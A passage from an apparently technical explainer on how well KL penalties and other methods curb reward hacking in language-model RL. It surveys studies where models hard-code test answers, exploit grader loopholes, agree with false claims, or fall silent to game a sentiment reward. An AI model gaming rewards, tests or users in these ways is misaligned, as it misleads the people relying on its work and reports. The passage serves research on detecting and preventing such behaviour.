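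That result is less impressive than it looks, because the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the SFT model's did. A model can get a low calibration error by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which doesn't show which answers are likely to be right. The method also relies on the reward model to judge quality, so if a persuasive wrong answer gets a high rating, the method will reward the language model for being confident in it.

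Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that models no longer lose points for admitting uncertainty. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula, t/(1−t), gives 3.) A model could then learn to guess when the stated penalty is low and abstain when it is high, instead of adopting one level of caution for every question.

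Damani and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also omits it when describing the usual GRPO objective for such rewards. Adding a penalty might make honest confidence harder to learn. The base model's average stated confidence was about 93% on questions it answered correctly only 40% of the time, so a penalty measured from that model would discourage the lower numbers that the new reward was meant to teach.

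## Would a tighter penalty solve the problem?

A larger β would prevent some reward hacks, but it would also block much of what reinforcement learning is meant to teach. It works best on exploits that are rare in the reference model. It slows the growth of common ones but can't push them below their starting rate. For some distributions of reward error, no value of β is large enough. In experiments, raising β has prevented a hack in some cases and made no visible difference in others. Where it worked, the model usually learned less.

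### The case for a larger β

Under the odds rule, doubling β reduces the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ to its square root. Suppose again that the reference model agrees with false claims 30% of the time and that agreement earns 0.2 points more than correction. At the optimum, the model agrees 76% of the time with β = 0.1, 54% with β = 0.2 and 39% with β = 0.5. This reduction is worthwhile for a developer who can't fix the reward.

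Agreement never falls below 30%, however large β becomes, because an infinite penalty returns the reference model, which already agrees 30% of the time. When the reward is pass or fail, a larger β also leaves the mix of passing answers unchanged. In the earlier programming problem, the reference model's programs were 1% honest and 10% hard-coded, so ten out of eleven passing programs were hard-coded. With a reward of 1 for passing, that ratio stays the same at the optimum for any β. The optimum is 79% hard-coded and 8% honest at β = 0.25, and 23% hard-coded and 2% honest at β = 1.

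A KL penalty can even do harm by preserving the reference model's mix of correct and wrong answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. The grader accepted the correct answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training without a penalty cut this share to about 2.5% and reached 98% accuracy. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the share stayed at 13% and accuracy reached only 82%. Without the penalty, training mostly removed the hack because the grader rejected each wrong answer on every other problem, which pushed its probability down.

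By contrast, when the same wrong answer passed on every problem, GRPO raised the share of wrong answers by 66 percentage points, so staying close to the reference model would have been better. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of rewarded answers is better than the mix training would reach.

A related problem arises when developers try to train bad outputs away. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that with any KL penalty, making bad outputs less likely lowers the return (reward minus penalty) of a model near the optimum.

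### What the penalty did to true reward

The best-known test of whether the penalty improves true quality is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labeled by this model. They then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to maximize a proxy's score, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

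As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve had the form

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy reward model. With the made-up values $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.4, the gold score is 1.5 at 5 nats, peaks at 1.8 at about 20 nats, and is back down to 1.1 at 80 nats.

Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths, and the gold score at each distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so its effect on the gold score resembled ending training early. In the made-up example, a penalty that held the policy at 5 nats would give a better model than a run that continued to 80. But a developer could get the same result by saving the unpenalized model at 5 nats, and a better one by saving it at 20.

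The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. This may be because the penalty discourages movement that earns no proxy reward, so more of the remaining movement goes into raising the proxy score. Because of this gap, the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they varied the penalty for only one size of policy and reward model. The experiment also defines the gold model as correct, so it covers a proxy's errors in imitating the gold model but not the gold model's own errors. It therefore can't show how a penalty affects sycophancy that raters themselves reward.

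### Newer tests of larger penalties

Answer length is a useful test because the reference model already writes answers of many lengths and raters tend to prefer longer ones. *ODIN* (2024) trained models with PPO at several values of β. A larger β kept answers from growing too long, but it also kept the model close to the SFT model and lowered its win score, which compares its answers with the SFT model's. Some of the drop may come from the judge, since language model judges also favor long answers. When the researchers also capped the reward, changing β had little effect.

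A tight KL limit may even increase a model's reliance on length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and similar methods, found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length. This makes sense if writing longer responses raises reward with less KL divergence than most other changes.

Larger penalties made little difference when a language model served as the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge then found similar reward hacking at every value. The description of this comparison doesn't include the rate of hacking before training, so we can't tell whether the exploits were already common.

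*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also found that a KL term changed training only slightly when models could exploit loopholes in simulated rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a one-billion-parameter summarization model. Larger values kept the model closer to its starting point but reduced exploration. According to the paper, β controls how far a model moves but not in which direction, so it discourages good and bad changes alike.

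The clearest success for a larger penalty was in a coding experiment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems whose test function had the same kind of loophole that Wu and Tang's models exploited. They measured hacking before training, and trained the model with and without a KL penalty. The table shows the results under the system prompt used in training.

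| Model | Hacking rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO without the penalty | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with β = 0.05 | 0% | 40.7% |

The penalty stopped the hack completely, but the model kept only 2.7 of the 7.4 points of accuracy it would otherwise have gained. The size of this loss is uncertain because accuracy varied by several points between runs without the penalty. Under the model's default prompt, there was no gain for the penalty to reduce, because ordinary GRPO hadn't improved accuracy.

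In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, by contrast, even larger values of β didn't reliably prevent hacking. However, those prompts described the hacks, while Qwen3-4B began with a measured hacking rate of zero. Even for Qwen3-4B, the exact optimum at β = 0.05 would probably include the hack, because an advantage of one point is again 20β. The penalty more likely worked by slowing training until the model no longer sampled the hack often enough to learn it. If so, a longer run might still produce hacking.

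Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also note that the KL penalty slows training and limits how much a model can learn. Moving far from the reference isn't always harmful. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a summarization model without a KL penalty, using a reward model designed to avoid overrating answers. The summarization model performed well even though it ended up far from the original data, where a strict limit on distance would have kept it from going.

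### Paying once for a simple behavior

A small KL divergence guarantees that outcomes the reference model almost never produces stay rare. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* how much this protects us when the reference model is only a learned imitation of people.

A policy can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose people never do a certain thing and the imitator does it 1% of the time. The divergence from people to imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is still a good model of them. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a penalty of zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

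A careful imitator can't avoid such mistakes in new situations. One hypothesis is that people will keep behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until a particular event first occurs, and then fall silent. Both hypotheses fit past data equally well. The idealized learner in the argument prefers hypotheses with shorter descriptions, but it doesn't rule out the longer one. If the extra condition takes 20 bits to describe, the learner still gives it a probability of at least about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million.

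Reinforcement learning can exploit that small probability. Once the event has occurred, a policy can act as the second hypothesis predicts, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. This limit holds however long the policy continues, because the imitator assigns the new behavior a higher probability as more of it appears.

"Do whatever earns the most reward" is simple enough to exploit in this way because it has a short description, even if the actions it leads to would horrify the people who supplied the data. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple, unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. More training data helps very little, because simple, unprecedented events run out extremely slowly.

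The proof assumes a learner that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real computer can do. The researchers therefore tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. It played a student in a conversation and also served as the reference model for a teacher trained with PPO. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply.

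The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. When the penalty was small, the teacher found a strategy whose high reward outweighed it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned anything useful. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained versions with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student responded with silence too, and the classifier scored each silent reply as neutral, worth 0.5 points. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the 256-token limit. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget on the same strategy but couldn't follow it as consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat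 teacher's 89% of the time.

The main results don't show how often the untrained model would fall silent, but the KL budget gives a lower bound on that rate. Always showing a behavior with prior $p$ takes at least $-\ln p$ nats, so a budget of 10 nats can make any behavior certain if its prior is at least $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from real teachers than its divergence from Mixtral suggests.

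Staying silent adds little KL divergence after the first few replies because each empty reply makes the next one more likely. Suppose the reference model leaves its first reply empty 1% of the time, its second 20% of the time if the first was empty, its third 50% of the time if the first two were empty, and each later reply 95% of the time if all the earlier ones were empty. Forty empty replies then add 8.8 nats in total, more than half of it from the first reply. If each reply had a separate 1% chance of being empty, the total would be 184 nats.

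The total divergence is therefore more informative than the average per token. Ten nats can make a 1-in-22,000 behavior certain, whether that averages 0.04 nats per token over 250 tokens or 0.001 over 10,000. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the average per token fell, but empty replies remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

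The reward can also grow with length while the initial KL penalty stays fixed. In the example with 8.8 nats, suppose each silent reply scores 0.1 points more than ordinary teaching, or 4 points more over forty replies. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts only 0.9 points. β would have to exceed 0.45 before constant silence scored worse than the reference model's normal behavior.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can incur the KL penalty just once, when it switches to a simple behavior. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that high-reward strategies are usually simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

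### When the reward has extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a condition under which a KL penalty can fail at any strength. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward's error. Among the reference model's answers, large errors may be rare, but it matters how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. The error is heavy-tailed if

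$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a distribution in which that probability falls as $1/x^3$ has a heavy tail.

Suppose the error in the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. One in a billion of the reference model's answers then has an error above 1,000, and the average error of these answers is 1,500. A policy that gives them 1 time in 1,000 gains 1.5 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Answers with errors above a million are far rarer, but a policy that gives them 1 time in 10,000 gains 150 points with a KL divergence of just 0.003 nats. A policy can therefore gain more reward while staying closer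 to the reference model by going further into the tail.

This doesn't work with an exponential tail. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, the top one-in-a-billion answers have an average error of about 22. Giving them 1 time in 1,000 again adds 0.013 nats to the KL divergence but raises the average error by only 0.02 points.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed reward allows policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true value has a light tail, these policies are on average no more useful than the reference model, since almost all of their answers are unchanged. The exact solution from earlier is also undefined, because $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is infinite for every β, however large. Capping the reward makes $Z(x)$ finite.

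If the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the optimum provably becomes arbitrarily good as β approaches zero, so a smaller β would be better.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked close to normal and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

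Sampling can't reveal much about one-in-a-billion answers, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable under Llama. Using it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and add about 0.02 points of reward. This is evidence against an easy heavy-tailed exploit in Starling, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

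If reward models have light tails, we still need to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true value aren't independent, so the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be worse. Flattery, for example, can raise an answer's score while making the answer less accurate. This can happen when many answers share a modest error, even if none has an extreme one.

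Heavy tails would matter more for unbounded rewards such as trading profits, where rare outcomes can be enormous. A pass-or-fail reward can't have heavy tails. Even with a heavy-tailed reward, the theorem shows only that the harmful policies exist, and ordinary training would probably never sample an answer with a prior probability of one in a billion.

### Which failures a larger β helps with

The effect of a larger β depends on whether an exploit is common in the reference model, rare but easy to continue once it starts, or the result of heavy-tailed errors. The table applies the odds rule to a common exploit, a rare one and a useful skill. Agreement, the common exploit, earns 0.2 points more than the alternative, and the other two each earn 1 point more.

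| Behavior | Rate in the reference model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with false claims | 30% | 96% | 76% | 54% | 39% |
| Rare, simple exploit | 1 in 22,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Useful skill | 1% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 60% | 7% |

A tighter penalty works best against the rare exploit. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 nearly eliminates it and leaves the useful skill at 60%. This works only because the skill was much more common than the exploit in the reference model. A valuable new method that the reference model uses once in 22,000 answers would be nearly eliminated too. The right β also depends on the length of the task. If the exploit earned 3 points over a longer task, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 would use it 99% of the time.

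For the common exploit, the same increase in β lowers agreement from 96% to 54%, but further increases mostly reduce useful learning. Limiting agreement to 40% requires a β of about 0.45, which leaves the useful skill at only 8%. By comparison, a β of about 0.19 is enough to limit the rare exploit to 1%, and it leaves the skill at 69%.

The table has no row for heavy-tailed errors because the exact optimum doesn't exist at any β. In a real training run, a larger β might still delay the model from finding an extreme answer, but it would also slow its learning of the useful skill.

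## What works where the penalty does not?

A method has to target a specific behavior to reduce it when the reference model already favors it. Developers can penalize the behavior in the reward or remove examples of it from the data used to train the reference model. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but both require developers to recognize the behavior. Some researchers have instead replaced the KL penalty with other regularizers. Some of these work better than KL, but they don't identify a common behavior as bad, so they mostly leave the original problem unsolved.

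### Penalizing the behavior in the reward

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from growing. Suppose we subtract an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. This multiplies the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ of each such answer by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, so the odds rule becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{m_0}$$

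Agreement stays at its starting rate when the last fraction equals 1. Solving for $\lambda$ gives their Theorem 6, converted to the β used here:

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty on agreeing answers is zero where training would not increase agreement anyway. If every agreeing answer earns Δ more than every correction, the penalty is exactly Δ. When scores vary more, the penalty can be far from the average gap. In the earlier example of rare but effective flattery, agreeing answers score 0.09 points less than corrections on average, but the penalty has to be 0.44 points at β = 0.1.

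The correction is the smallest in the sense of KL divergence. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the optimum under the corrected reward, $\pi^*$ the optimum under the original one, and $A$ an indicator that is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi^*) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]\big)$$

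When the correction is active, $\pi_\lambda$ agrees exactly as often as the reference model. If $\pi$ agrees no more often than that, the last term can't be negative, and neither can the first. So $\pi$ is at least as far from $\pi^*$ as $\pi_\lambda$ is. The regularized objective falls by β for every nat of divergence from $\pi^*$, so $\pi_\lambda$ also scores highest on that objective among policies that agree no more often than the reference model.

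This minimal change does not correct the mix of agreeing answers, because subtracting the same amount from all of them preserves their relative probabilities under $\pi^*$. In the flattery example, agreement returns to 30%, but more than 99% of the agreeing answers now use the effective flattery, compared with 1% in the reference model, so users would find the agreement more persuasive.

Estimating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of work and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single value for all prompts with false claims. The single value keeps agreement steady only on average. In the earlier mixture, the reward favors agreement by 2β on 35% of prompts and correction by 2β on the rest. A $\lambda$ of about 1.24β returns overall agreement to its starting rate of 17%, but agreement still rises from 30% to 48% on the first group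 and falls from 10% to 0.4% on the second.

The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and knowledge of which claims are false. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief only mildly. Training will favor agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time and the detector misses 5% of agreeing answers. If the reward for agreement is 2β higher than for correction, and the penalty cancels this advantage when the detector catches the answer, agreement rises only to 36%. If the reward is 10β higher, agreement rises to 99.8%, almost all of it undetected.

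Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the correction in training. They point out that a reliable detector makes reducing sycophancy fairly straightforward. The harder question is whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

The closest test is earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the reward model's internal activations to separate sycophantic answers from others. They then scaled the probe's score to vary about three quarters as much as the reward and subtracted it from the reward.

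In one experiment, a chat model gave feedback on 300 poems after being told that the user either liked or disliked the poem, and best-of-N chose among up to 32 answers. As N grew, the user's opinion affected the tone of the feedback more under the original reward and less under the corrected one. The corrected reward subtracts a probe score that is negative for clearly non-sycophantic answers. Those answers therefore gain reward, so this method can push sycophancy below its starting rate.

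Best-of-N is an easy test for the probe, though, because the model that writes the answers never changes. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write sycophantic answers that the probe misjudges, and Papadatos and Freedman cite evidence that probes can be brittle.

### Finding new hacks during training

Both of those penalties target a behavior that developers already suspect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for unexpected behaviors during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, labeled by whether the reward model's scores would reinforce them, and can add one undesirable habit to a list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points.

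A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on clinical counseling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, its score on an outside counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The final score on the writing benchmark was 54.8 without the penalties and 60.5 with them.

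The habits look harmless in a single answer. Without the penalties, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, "Okay" spread in the same way until the list included a penalty for it. Many of the common habits persisted at low rates.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons that favored answers without the listed habits to the original 30,000, then trained a new policy with the retrained reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the new policy's hacks were mostly different from the earlier ones, so repairing a reward model once may not be enough.

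Both runs used a KL term borrowed from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at a strength the paper doesn't state. Lambert reports that Moonshot's recipes have no reference model, so this term probably measures distance from the model that generated the batch. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the penalties would interact with the usual KL penalty.

This method should find common habits easily, because they appear in the first batch. It can't find a hack until the policy starts using it, and the language model that writes the list also has to identify the habit as bad. Repeated openings are easy to detect, but the model can flag agreement with a false claim only if it can identify the claim as false.

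### Improving the reference model first

Methods that only prevent growth, including the penalty from Theorem 6, cannot bring the rate below the reference model's own. A larger penalty can, but it has to counteract the reference model's existing tendency as well as cancel the reward gap. With a gap of 2β, keeping agreement at the reference model's 30% requires a penalty of 2β, and reducing it to 5% requires 4.1β. The alternative is to lower the reference model's rate before reinforcement learning begins.

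Khalifa and colleagues compared this approach with four others in Countdown-Code, where about 190 hacks in the SFT data were enough to seed hacking. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had hacked most. Their list of training settings includes no KL coefficient, so the results don't measure how the remedies work in combination with a known penalty.

| Remedy | What it requires | Hacking | Problems solved honestly |
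|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks before SFT | Checking each SFT example once | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Subtract reward for hacking | Detecting tampering in every answer | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild warning in the prompt | Naming the forbidden edits | Below 20% | Levels off near 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Naming the forbidden edits | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
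| Ask for the hack in training, then remove the request | Describing the hack | Almost none without the request | Falls early, then partly recovers |

Removing the hacks from the SFT data worked best, and the developers had to check a fixed set of examples only once. But this works only when the model learns to hack from that data. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack in the same environment without any SFT on the task, so there were no examples to filter. Checking is also harder outside arithmetic, because no program can determine whether, for example, an answer is flattery.

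Developers can also add good examples to the training data. According to Papadatos and Freedman, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about language research, paired with correct answers that didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy on such questions fell by an average of 20%, but the improvement didn't carry over to politics or philosophy. A reference model trained this way could therefore seem much less sycophantic on the topics it was trained on but remain just as sycophantic on others.

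### Penalties and warnings in Countdown-Code

The reward penalty gave 1 point for an honest pass, 0 for a failure and 1 − $d$ for a hack, with $d$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger deductions suppressed hacking more. Even with the largest deduction, a hack earned more than a failure, so the method works mainly by rewarding honest solutions more than hacks when the model can find them.

In the hard programming problem from earlier, the reference model finds an honest solution in 1% of attempts and hard-codes the answer in 10%. With β = 0.1 and no deduction for hacks, the odds rule implies that hacks make up 91% of answers at the optimum. A deduction of 0.25 lowers this to 45%, and one of 0.75 lowers it to about 0.5%. But if the model never solves the problem honestly, hacks still rise from 10% to 58% with the 0.75 deduction. Only a deduction of a full point would remove the incentive to hack.

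In Countdown-Code, a program can detect every hack by comparing the edited files with the originals. That comparison would miss special-casing, which leaves the tests untouched. Still, the benefit carried over to some extent. As the deduction increased, the share of passing solutions that a judge considered cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. Most of that cheating was hard-coding, which the deduction had never targeted directly.

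Warnings in the prompt suppressed hacking faster than the deductions did, but they also made the model worse at solving problems honestly. Under the strict version, which warned that any attempt to bypass the checks would invalidate the solution, the model stopped solving problems altogether. Khalifa and colleagues don't explain this collapse, but it shows why a falling hack rate is weak evidence on its own, since the rate is also zero for a model that never passes the test.

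### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, the last remedy in the table, describes the loophole in the training prompt and invites the model to use it. Developers leave that text out of prompts after training. The aim is to teach the model to hack on request rather than in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for the bad behavior outside the range of ordinary prompts.

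*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the idea by using SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model on code that consisted entirely of reward hacks. With two of the four prompts tested, the model ended up better than it had started, probably because the examples still taught it syntax and how to follow instructions. The wording mattered, since four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

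In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked almost every time when the prompt contained the invitation to hack, and almost never when it didn't. A KL penalty would do little to stop this hacking during training, as with the hacks described in the UK experiments' prompts. But users' prompts don't contain the invitation, and on those prompts the models mostly kept their old behavior. This suggests that inoculation keeps hacking from becoming more common on ordinary prompts, but doesn't remove hacking that is already common there.

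The later paper *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews research in which the method gave only partial protection against hacking in reinforcement learning. Some of the method's effect may come from training with a fixed prompt, regardless of its content. Sentences that resemble the invitation can also trigger the bad behavior later, even if they mean the opposite, so a developer who deploys the model with a warning against cheating may cause it to cheat. Anthropic nevertheless describes using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

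### Flatter solutions and moving references

Gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with one that favors flat solutions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely change its reward. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the training objective. To estimate the effect of this term, they compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it, and compute it again. The second computation adds little to training time because generating answers takes much longer than computing a gradient.

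The argument is that a sharp peak in the reward, where one answer scores far higher than a nearly identical one, is probably an error in the reward model. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. Neither assumption fits text very well, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

The table compares Qwen2.5 models trained in two ways. The first column shows how often a 3-billion-parameter assistant's answers beat reference answers. The other two columns show accuracy on grade-school math when a small language model graded the training answers.

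| Training | Assistant, 3B | Math, 0.5B | Math, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

For the assistant, the researchers tuned the strength of each method, so the KL baseline is fair. But the hacks they describe in the math runs are odd text that fooled the grader, such as excessive brackets and new HTML tags. They don't report how often the starting models wrote such text, and they didn't measure sycophancy.

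Gradient regularization may not catch sycophancy. A model can agree with someone in many ways, and a reward model that favors agreement will probably score most of them highly. Sycophancy would then be a flat but incorrect solution. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor such solutions, although they didn't see this happen.

One of their results is more encouraging. When a rule-based reward covered both correct answers and correct formatting, the half-billion-parameter model trained without regularization focused too much on formatting, which is easier to learn. Gradient regularization gave slightly worse formatting but raised accuracy to 56.2%, compared with 52.1% without regularization and 44.2% with a KL penalty. Formatting is ordinary text, so the method may help when an easy habit competes with a harder skill, though formatting differs from a habit that earns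 reward for being wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. On a summarization task, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a larger reward model. They made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

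Resets look risky for a common exploit because each one makes the exploit's growth so far part of the new reference, and the penalty stops discouraging it. Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by the same factor, so the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as for one round with a penalty of β/$i$. A behavior that starts at 30% with a reward gap of 2β reaches 76% after one round, 96% after two and 99% after three. But lowering a fixed β didn't reproduce the benefits of resets in the experiments, so those benefits must come from something about the training process. Ackermann and colleagues attribute them to flatter solutions.

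### Measuring distance differently

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) changes the penalty in two ways. First, it compares the trained and reference models' occupancy measures, which cover the situations each model ends up in as well as the actions it chooses. Second, it replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1$ under the trained model, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm.

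They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over what the reference model does, and measure both improvements in standard deviations under the reference model. If $r$ is positive,

$$\text{true improvement} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, for example, the true reward must have improved if the proxy improved by more than 0.6 times the square root of the divergence.

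Comparing occupancy instead of actions matters most in long tasks, where small changes in each action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4, slightly below the reference policy's −72.6. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised it to −47.6. For single answers in a chat, comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing actions, so only the change from KL to chi-squared matters. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Training without regularization scored 9.16.

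Laidlaw and colleagues designed the method for hacks that the reference policy almost never shows. In their traffic simulation, for example, automated cars blocked a highway entrance to raise the average speed, which human drivers hardly ever do. The penalty gap between rare and common exploits is larger with chi-squared than with KL. Raising a behavior from one in a million to 90% gives a square-root term of at least 900, but raising it from 30% to 90% gives one of only about 1.3. The corresponding KL divergences are 12.1 and 0.79 nats.

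The bound doesn't solve this problem either, because it concerns average true reward. On prompts where the proxy reward favors agreement with false claims, it may be negatively correlated with the true reward, and the theorem doesn't cover those prompts taken alone. Average true reward could rise across all prompts while sycophancy grew on these.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model itself. Their cautious imitator keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how a human demonstrator behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose that under one hypothesis the demonstrator corrects a claim 60% of the time and agrees 40% of the time, while under another the figures are 90% and 10%. The imitator corrects the claim 60% of the time, agrees 10%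 of the time, and asks a person the remaining 30%.

With high probability, the true hypothesis stays among the plausible ones, so the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. This prevents a policy from staying close to the imitator while doing things people never do, which was possible with an ordinary imitator. The imitator also asks for help less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite.

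The method isn't practical yet, because the imitator is impossible to compute exactly and nobody has a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models may be a step toward one. The guarantee is also strong only for things the demonstrators never do, so the method would do little about common human habits. If the demonstrators agree with false claims 30% of the time, a policy that always agrees can be as little as 1.2 nats from them.

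### What to measure before and during training

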